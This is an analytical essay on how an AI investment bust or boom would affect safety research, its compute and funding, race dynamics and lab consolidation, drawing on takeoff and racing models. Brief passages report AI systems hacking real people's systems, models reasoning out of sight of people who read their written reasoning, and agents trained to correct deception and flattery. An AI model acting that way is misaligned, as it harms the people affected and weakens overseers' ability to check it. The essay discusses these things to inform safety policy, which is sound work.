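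In the main scenario, the lab's compute quadruples every year. Half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same equations, a year of safety research at the 5% share reduces all later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. But the lab needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point in capability and only three more to finish, and those last three months account for three-quarters of the hazard.

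These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan derived the value of safety research from the group's judgment that strict regulation would cut the risk to about 40%, treating such regulation as a one-year pause. The scenario therefore assumes that a year of safety research is valuable and can't be used as evidence that it is. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5–10%, so comparisons between cases are more informative than the percentages.

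### Slower and faster compute growth

Gan's equations also give the length of the takeoff at other rates of compute growth, if the lab starts with the same compute and divides it the same way.

| Yearly growth of compute | Length of takeoff | Halfway point to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.4-fold (a flat budget) | 26.2 months | 5.5 months |
| Twofold | 22.5 months | 4.2 months |
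| Fourfold (Gan's scenario) | 18.0 months | 2.9 months |
| Eightfold | 15.2 months | 2.2 months |

Cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year delays the end by four and a half months. The effect is milder than in the Whitfill forecast, where progress slowed by half, because here the lab makes progress with the compute it already has, and its AI speeds up the research further.

A slowdown that begins during the takeoff adds less time. If compute stopped growing on the first day, the takeoff would last 13.7 months longer. Stopping growth at month 6 would add 5.3 months, at month 12 five weeks, and at month 15 about eight days, because by then the lab would already have nearly all the compute it was going to use. A shortfall that began in 2028 might therefore add little time on the AI Futures Project's 2027 timetable.

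### Does safety research need chips?

Gan's main scenario assumes that the speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute a lab gives to safety, not the amount. A lab that spends 5% of 100,000 chips on safety learns as fast as one that spends 5% of a million. In this scenario, a compute shortage therefore slows capability research but not safety research.

Gan also tests a version in which the number of chips matters. Half of the learning still needs no dedicated compute, because a lab can learn by studying its AI in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on safety. The next table shows both versions at different rates of compute growth, along with a case in which safety research achieves nothing. Following Gan's method, the danger in each column is scaled so that the fourfold case has a 75% risk.

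| Yearly growth of compute | Learning depends on share | Learning partly depends on amount | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 79% | 91% |
| 1.4-fold | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Twofold | 71% | 76% | 81% |
| Fourfold | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Eightfold | 78% | 74% | 71% |

A slowdown lowers the risk in the first column and raises it slightly in the second. In Gan's equations, capability research also grows with the square root of compute, so a shortage slows it and the chip-dependent half of safety research equally. The lab therefore reaches each level of capability with no more chip-dependent safety research than before. Only the other half of safety research benefits from the delay, and its gain does not quite offset the longer exposure.

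A lab could avoid much of this problem by protecting its safety budget. If it had only half the compute it expected, it could raise the safety share from 5% to 10% and still run every safety experiment it had planned.

### Automated alignment research

An Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gives some idea of how much compute safety research uses. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked as alignment researchers, trying to correct ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

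The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

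This research took so little compute that a lab could keep up work on the same scale in almost any bust. The agents produced 1,601 methods, which at half an hour each makes about 800 chip-hours of training, or $4,000 at the $5 an hour SpaceX was asking for H200s. Scoring the models and running the agents cost extra, but an agent costs only about $4 an hour.

Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to need far more compute. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Suppose testing one method took 1,000 chips for two days. Testing 1,601 methods would take 77 million chip-hours, more than the 69 million that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs on H100s. Safety research would then compete with the next frontier model for chips, and the second column of the risk table would be more realistic.

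But the agents could improve only what they could score, and people had chosen the tests. AI models still design such tests badly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are hard for people to check. Automated research could then contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and a lab would wrongly conclude that its next system was safe. More compute would produce more of this research without making it easier to check. A slowdown would help if people used the time to check the research.

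### Work that needs people, and work that needs frontier models

Different kinds of safety work would gain different amounts from the same delay.

| Main need | Examples | Effect of a compute shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Time and skilled people | Theory, technical standards, building institutions | Gains nearly all of the delay, while salaries last |
| Access to frontier models | Evaluations, interpretability | Gains more time with each model, but sees new kinds of fault later |
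| Large amounts of compute | Automated research with long runs | Slows down along with capability research |

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work, want to use facts about what an AI has learned to calculate how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting to see it happen. If a system misbehaves once in a billion requests, a million tests have only a one in a thousand chance of catching it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how about 15 months of work on concrete mathematical problems clarified ARC's wider aims, which led to further technical progress. This kind of research depends on a few people thinking for a long time, so two extra years could make a large difference.

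Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, depends more on access. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on a long-term attempt to explain neural networks completely. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in ways that needed investigation, including hacking real people's systems. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

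Both teams are responding sensibly to the models they have now, but their choice affects how much a slowdown would help. Projects that pay off within 18 months would probably finish anyway. Fewer people are now working on the attempt at a complete explanation, which might benefit from an extra three years. The teams could move people back if they expected a long slowdown, but they would have little warning of a bust. They might lose a year of the slowdown before they were confident it would last.

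### Time gained by choice and time gained through a bust

A deliberate pause can reduce risk much more than slower compute growth that causes the same delay. Halving compute growth delays the end of Gan's takeoff by four and a half months and leaves a 71% risk if learning depends on the share of compute. If the lab instead waited four and a half months at the start and then followed its original path, the risk would be 61%, or 46% if it also moved its capability research chips to safety during the wait. The pause works better because the lab waits while its AI is still weak, whereas slower compute growth adds five or six weeks to the dangerous second half of the takeoff.

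The gap is wider for longer delays. A one-year pause at the start, with research chips moved to safety, leaves a 15% risk, while a bust that completely stopped compute growth on the same day would leave a 63% risk, even though it would delay the end by longer.

A lab that pauses by choice also keeps receiving new chips, which give it spare compute that a lab in a bust doesn't have. After a year of fourfold growth, it can follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the freed three-eighths for safety research.

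That surplus, a compute overhang, can also be dangerous, because an impatient lab could use it to race through the steps it had put off. Gan assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rapid catching up is more dangerous than that, a pause could backfire. A bust carries less of this risk and restrains several labs at once, whereas a lab that pauses alone may lose its lead.

The best time for a pause depends on how long safety knowledge stays useful. In the main scenario, the best time is the beginning. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete over the takeoff, and stronger AI triples the productivity of safety research, the best time for a one-year pause is month 9. Waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%, so pausing too early does little harm. Pausing very late can increase the risk. A bust could come early or late, because it begins when lenders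 lose confidence.

Labs could also do more safety research without delaying development. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines whether the chips for it should come from customers or from capability research. If they come from customers, capability research can continue on schedule. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, one such transfer lowers the risk by 29 points, far more than halving compute growth does. A lab that lost customers in a bust could use its idle chips for safety research, if it could still afford to run them.

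### Would alignment researchers be studying the wrong systems?

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an online essay, argues that a bust would show large language models (LLMs) are not the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Researchers would have more time to prepare for AGI, but the public would dismiss their warnings as hype. If the essay is right, much of today's alignment research would concern AI that never becomes very dangerous.

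A bust alone would be poor evidence for this. The essay accepts that AI could transform the economy and still be a bubble, because cheap open-weight models could stop the leading companies from charging enough to cover their costs. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. It describes businesses getting little from AI and LLM performance improving only slowly outside coding, but Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

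A commenter on the essay replies that a survivor such as Google could hire failed rivals' researchers and take over their nearly finished data centres. The commenter estimates that the best models of 2031 might use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as those in use when the essay appeared, and that a bust might reduce that by up to a factor of three, which would still leave at least a 65-fold increase. In that case, alignment researchers would still be studying the right systems.

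Standards, institutions and tests of behaviour concern what an AI does, so they would mostly carry over if a plateau in capabilities led developers to new designs. Tools that interpret the internal activity of today's models might need rebuilding.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much benefit is lost when safety knowledge doesn't carry over to later systems. A one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 60 points if all the knowledge carries over and by 44 points if only half does, so losing half would remove about a quarter of the benefit. After a change of design, more than half of the knowledge might no longer apply, but developers would need time to make the new design as capable as the old one, and alignment researchers could use that time to study it.

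## Who would pay for safety work after a bust?

Frontier labs that survived a bust would probably still pay for most safety work. Foundations that own AI shares could afford to give more than they do now, even if share prices fell very far. Outside research groups that depend on yearly grants would be more vulnerable to a bust. Much of the money they hope for is in shares that donors can't sell yet, and most donors haven't said how much of it will go to AI safety.

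### What the labs spend

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is close to the 5% in Gan's main scenario. But that week may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that went to research and development, as at OpenAI in 2025, safety compute cost roughly $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year, not counting salaries.

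Anthropic could keep paying its compute bill for some time. It has $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. That cash would cover compute at the third-quarter rate for more than three years, even with no revenue. But the company has also committed to about $800 billion of future compute, so the bill will grow. OpenAI has a more immediate problem with sales. Its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

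A lab in financial trouble would save little by cutting only safety research. On the figures above, Anthropic would reduce its compute bill by only about 3% if it stopped all of it. Safety research is more likely to shrink along with everything else. A commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an online essay from early 2025, points out that labs can reduce training and research at short notice, whereas data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. If a lab halved its research compute and kept safety's share at 6%, its safety researchers would have half as much compute.

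### Foundations, donors and governments

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025. It was then the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of its assets were OpenAI equity and rights to more shares. The foundation gave away only about $41 million that year.

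The OpenAI Foundation has since sped up its grantmaking. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026) reports that in eight months it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million. But AI safety is a small part of its work. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* lists disease research, jobs and community programmes alongside "AI resilience". Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million in planned resilience grants across biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. An even split would give model safety about $33 million.

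If the foundation's stake lost 80% of its value, roughly what the Nasdaq lost after the dot-com boom, it would still be worth $33 billion, enough to fund $1 billion of grants a year for three decades. Raising the cash would be harder, because the foundation would have to sell shares when few investors wanted them.

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker founded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. That total includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The couple also invested early in Anthropic and moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, whose parent Meta is one of the largest spenders on AI chips, so a crash could reduce the value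 of both his fortune and the Anthropic stake at once.

AI safety work lost a donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and its founder's charitable fund failed with it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal research charity, told Pollard that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, have learned not to rely heavily on one funder. But having several funders gives a research group little extra protection if they all hold AI shares.

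Some charities have begun to expand because they expect AI money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health work, to $1 billion, partly because it expected far more funding. If AI safety funders also expand early and the money never comes, they may have to withdraw support from groups that have just hired people.

Government institutes depend less directly on share prices, but they change with politics. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Labs also pay for some of the research governments organise. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund the British institute created (Business Today, 2026). A bust could therefore shrink a public fund even if the government contributed the same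 amount.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, part of which went to selling shareholders. The price reached $114.99 on the first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two trading days later it closed at $87.64, 24% below that peak.

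Staff and founders' shares, which used to be hard to sell, now trade on a public market, but their owners are not yet free to sell them. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three charitable commitments and the restrictions on each. The table applies an 80% fall to each commitment.

| Commitment | Value at $87.64 a share | Value after an 80% fall | When holders can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
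| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | $15bn | No timetable for grants yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $70bn | $14bn | By mid-May 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $118bn | $24bn | Part around mid-May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The fund and the employee scheme alone would still be worth $29 billion after such a fall, more than three times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. So AI safety might still have enough potential donors after a severe bust. But researchers could be short of money for a year or two, because an employee who wants to fund a safety group in January 2027 may have to wait until spring to sell shares. If the bust came before then, the employee would have to sell at the lower price or wait for a recovery.

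The founders' pledge is the least reliable of the three. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on recipients. The pledge's value also depends on the share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the private share price in October. At the November offer price, the same pledge was worth $112 billion.

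Two features make the other commitments more sensitive to a boom. For each share that employees pledge, Anthropic adds three if they are longer-serving and one if they are newer. The company's board may also give the Public Benefit Fund another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50%, and a share price of about $124.50 would trigger the next addition. Neither commitment is reserved for AI safety.

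### Pressure from shareholders

Before the filing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that a listing would make the company either put shareholders' interests ahead of its mission or adopt a share structure that kept the founders in control. Anthropic chose the second, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes. A special share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter.

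Outside investors therefore can't vote out the board for spending too much on safety. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would hurt the people who control the company. Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and most of them own shares. Anthropic may also need to sell more shares to pay for compute, and a low price would reduce the money it raises. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public-benefit duties.

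The charitable commitments through the Public Benefit Fund and the employee scheme together involve about 1.6 billion shares. If Anthropic delayed a dangerous model and its share price fell 10% as a result, these commitments would lose about $14 billion in value. An employee who hopes to pay for safety research with Anthropic shares therefore has a reason to oppose a delay that would itself improve safety.

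There is little evidence yet of how Anthropic would choose. Mowshowitz argues that in the filing the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. Companies usually try to reassure investors in such documents, so a decision to delay or release a profitable model would be better evidence.

### Do companies short of money cut safety?

Evidence from the airline industry suggests that safety may suffer when profits fall. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly at smaller airlines. This is a correlation, and bad management could cause both low profits and accidents.

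Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) addressed that problem more directly in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They matched government injury records for American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher when companies had more debt. They then looked at events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a temporary tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad. Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, which makes it more likely that money was the cause.

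A company that skips maintenance or training saves money today, but the accident that work would have prevented may never happen or may come years later. An AI lab deciding whether to cancel an alignment project could face the same choice with even weaker feedback, because it can't count the catastrophes its safety team prevented, while airlines and factories can count accidents and injuries. A lab would also bear only a small part of the cost of a disaster that harmed millions of people, whereas an employer pays at least some of the cost of its workers' injuries.

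Other differences make cuts less damaging at a lab. An airline that saves on maintenance keeps flying the same planes, but a lab short of money would probably also train fewer dangerous models. Some safety work also helps sell the product, since business customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or leaks their data. A lab would have commercial reasons to keep that work and drop research on systems that don't exist yet. Neither study covers anything like research on future systems, so their estimates can't predict how much of it labs would cut.

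The clearest examples of safety cuts at labs happened while money was plentiful. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, 20% of the compute it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, its co-lead, wrote as he left that the team had struggled to get compute. In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI.

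Some members of these teams moved elsewhere in the company, so it's unclear from the closures alone how much work stopped. OpenAI was attracting large investments when it closed them, which suggests that managers' priorities can matter as much as cash. A bust would force managers to rank projects more strictly, and researchers whose work was already a low priority would be most at risk.

### Safety work during a boom

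A spending overshoot could increase a lab's safety budget while making safety a smaller part of its research. Suppose a lab gives 6% of its research compute to safety, then quadruples its total research compute each year but triples the safety portion. After two years, the safety team has nine times as much compute, but its share has fallen to 3.4%.

In Gan's main scenario, the smaller share would make safety researchers learn more slowly than before. In the version where the number of chips matters, the chip-dependent half of their learning would be three times as fast, but capability research four times as fast, because both speeds grow with the square root of compute.

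Hiring people for safety work is harder than getting chips, partly because universities and charities have no shares to offer, while many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell theirs. As lab shares rise, a researcher gives up more money by choosing a non-profit over a lab. A boom also creates more capability jobs for researchers already at a lab to move into. But an employee who has sold enough shares can afford to leave for a lower-paid safety job or fund a project directly. The restrictions on selling delay this until at least spring 2027 for many Anthropic staff.

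Donors may struggle to spend a windfall well for the same reason. In an estimate cited by Pollard, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe puts potential extra giving from leading American AI companies at $37 billion a year or more. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, warned that charitable money is hard to put to use. If experienced safety researchers are scarce, doubling grants may mostly raise their pay.

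### Could a bust help outside researchers?

A bust would ease the shortage of people for safety work. Labs would lay off engineers and researchers, and those who stayed would have less to lose by leaving. Outside groups could hire some of them at salaries they would have turned down during the boom. However, some recruits would already have been doing safety work at a lab, so the field would gain fewer people than these groups hired. Recruits from labs would also lose access to their lab's unreleased models, which matters for evaluations and interpretability.

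Compute would be cheaper as well. At November's median list price of $3.92 an hour, $1 million rents an H100 chip for about 255,000 hours. At $1 an hour after a bust, it would rent a million. But a group whose budget fell by three-quarters at the same time could afford only about as much compute as before, and a quarter of the staff. A group whose donors hold cash would benefit much more from the lower price.

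Hiring displaced researchers would cost little by the standards of the boom. At $300,000 a year each including overheads, 100 researchers would cost $30 million, slightly less than model safety would receive if the OpenAI Foundation split its planned resilience grants evenly. A donor might also find useful projects quickly. In explaining its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI pointed to a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed.

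## Would fewer surviving AI companies be safer?

If there were fewer frontier labs, they would probably race less hard, which would make AI development safer. But a bust might not reduce the number of frontier labs, because most of the companies it would bankrupt are neoclouds, which don't train frontier models. Labs close to bankruptcy may also take more risks than healthy ones.

### Who would fail first?

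There are hundreds of neoclouds, and some industry executives expect only seven to ten to remain, according to a report by The Information that 정 cites. *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (クラウド Watch, 2026) mentions a forecast that more than 80% will struggle to stay independent. In *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, Gibson (2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData expects neoclouds without strong backers to merge or sell themselves, and to do so faster if the planned stock market listings of Nscale and Lambda go badly.

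Even if 200 neoclouds closed, the number of competing AI labs would stay the same, but labs that rent their compute would have fewer suppliers. Anthropic, for example, committed about $35 billion to the neocloud Lambda in 2026, on top of its Nscale deal. Without neoclouds, it would depend more on Google and SpaceX, which run rival labs.

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI have rich owners. In October Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centres, Feeley reports. SpaceX, which also earns money from rockets and satellite internet, had just borrowed $40 billion for chips. Musk competes with neoclouds for tenants, but the high yields on CoreWeave's bonds support his point. A rich owner could still close its lab if shareholders lost patience.

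OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside capital. Anthropic's cash gives it some protection, while OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn. A bust might therefore reduce these five labs to three or four, but is unlikely to leave only one.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition can make AI development more dangerous. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

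A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

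s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and e both equal 1, five competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If there are only two teams, each chooses 0.5, and the risk is 50%. The table shows results from the paper's formulas for other cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Full enmity, no knowledge of capabilities | Half enmity, no knowledge | Half enmity, each knows its own capability | Half enmity, everyone knows everyone's |
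|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Fewer teams means less risk in every column. Risk rises when teams know how they compare with their rivals, because they adjust their precautions to their position. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to keep up, and so does a leader that sees a close rival behind it.

However, more teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more (μ = 5) and each team knows only its own capability. At half enmity, the risk is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the winner among five is more likely to be strong enough to win without cutting corners.

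A bust could also change how much the surviving labs mind losing. A lab with plenty of money can survive coming second, but one that has to repay loans may go bankrupt if a rival takes its customers. If a bust reduced three labs to two but raised their enmity (how much they mind losing) from 0.5 to 1, the risk in the no-knowledge case would rise from 33% to 50%.

### The number of labs and the size of the prize

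*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model behind Gan's earlier estimates of the value of delay. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total hazard by at least this amount:

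N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the rate at which they discount future profits, set at 0.25% a month. κ, set at 0.075, measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning. π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half when there are three labs.

This hurdle rises with the number of labs because each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. It is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four.

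| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize a third as large | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize three times as large | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

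Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 points, and shrinking the prize to a third of its size lowers it by slightly more. But the prize matters only relative to what a lab would be worth without it, so if a bust cut both by the same proportion, the labs would race just as hard as before.

Labs short of money may also care less about profits in the distant future. If two surviving labs discounted those profits at 2% a month, their hurdle would be 8.5%, slightly above that of three healthy labs, and the safety benefit of losing a competitor would disappear.

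A common rule on research spending reduces the risk much more than losing a competitor does. The main benefit of fewer labs may therefore be that they can more easily agree on such a rule and check that everyone follows it.

If Gan's starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. His model also gives every lab the same compute no matter how many labs there are, but the survivors of a bust could buy their failed rivals' chips.

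*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety, which raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when it arrives if there are few competitors, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous if there are many. With many competitors, firms may also keep racing even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a catastrophe at a rival would hurt them anyway.

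So survivors that bought up cheap chips could be safer than the same number of labs without them, although they would reach AGI sooner.

### What would be lost with fewer labs?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines the extreme case of merging all Western AGI development into one project. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that this would probably be harmful because it would concentrate too much power. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover that someone had secretly trained an AI to serve a small group. Rules could require the project to share access, but a government could drop those rules later, whereas competing companies have to sell access to survive.

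Competition can also improve safety. Labs examine each other's systems for faults, and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Some of this pressure would remain if only two or three private labs survived.

Fewer labs would probably try fewer approaches to safety. Suppose each lab's method has an independent 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that at least one method is flawed is 41% with five labs and 19% with two, but the chance that every method is flawed is 0.001% with five and 1% with two. Fewer labs are safer if a single flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, while variety is worth more if sound systems can detect and contain a flawed one. Two labs that copied each other's methods would have little of either advantage, because one flaw could affect both.

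Having fewer companies could make security better or worse. Forethought points out that a single project gives thieves fewer systems to attack and can afford better protection, but is also a more valuable target. If its model leaked, no other lab would have a comparable model that was still secret.

Fewer companies could also have more influence over their regulators. A government that relies on two labs for cyber defence and technical advice will hesitate to suspend either of them. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Two companies could reach agreement more easily than six, either on stricter standards or on standards that suit themselves.

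Labs can get some benefits of a merger without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that coordinated safety research could prevent a race to the bottom.

### Open-weight models three months behind

Closing a frontier lab does little to limit access to capable AI if anyone can soon download a similar model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model on an index of test scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gap may be larger, because labs may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4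 months, based on METR's time horizons.

Having two surviving labs instead of five would make little difference to misuse, because a criminal who can't get a closed model to help with a cyberattack can wait a few months and run an open one with its safeguards removed.

Open-weight developers may also count as competitors. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives three months before its only rival has just a 56% chance of winning the prize. If Moonshot, an open-weight developer, could stay that close behind, the failure of one American lab would leave more competitors than the remaining American companies.

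A bust might hurt these developers too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the model's weights lets other companies run it on their own chips, and chips would be cheaper after a bust. But if Moonshot could no longer afford to train new models, its existing ones would fall further behind the frontier every month.

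Good, cheap open models could help cause the closed labs' failures. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that such models could destroy frontier labs' profit margins. Losing those margins would weaken the incentive to race, but it would also remove money that pays for much of today's safety research.

### A lab sold in distress

The most dangerous period may come before a failing lab stops competing. Suppose a lab will go bankrupt within six months unless it releases a new model, and the model has a 5% chance of causing damage worth far more than the company. The shareholders will get nothing if the lab goes bankrupt or if the damage occurs, so they have a financial incentive to release the model, while the public bears the risk.

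*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how pressure to survive adds to the pressure to win the market, and proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes. Insurers would require minimum precautions. A lab that couldn't afford the premium would have to stop developing frontier models, which might be the right outcome.

Whether an AI lab's safety commitments survive a sale depends on what the buyer acquires. A buyer of the whole company takes on its contracts and legal duties but can usually replace the board and rewrite voluntary policies. In a bankruptcy, the buyer may acquire only the model weights, code and chips, in which case the old company's promises about testing or safety research would not normally bind the buyer.

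Special governance offers limited protection against creditors. Anthropic's founders' share and Long-Term Benefit Trust prevent impatient shareholders from taking control, but lenders don't need shareholders' votes to demand repayment. In an insolvency, they would want to sell to the highest bidder, even one with the worst safety record. The trust could still elect most of Anthropic's board after such a sale, but the board might no longer control any models. The OpenAI Foundation would have the same problem if OpenAI's creditors forced a sale.

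Laws that apply to whoever develops or runs a model would still cover the buyer. Competition authorities could also make a merger conditional on keeping the seller's safety commitments, if their legal powers allowed it. But American authorities can accept a merger they would otherwise oppose if the seller would fail without it, and they would have little time to negotiate conditions with a lab that had only weeks of cash left.

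### More entrants or fewer in a boom?

A spending overshoot would bring in more labs if revenue grew faster than the cost of reaching the frontier. Forethought reasons that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. For example, if reaching the frontier costs $50 billion and the market is worth $200 billion, up to four equal competitors could recover their costs. If the cost rises to $150 billion and the market to $300 billion, only two could.

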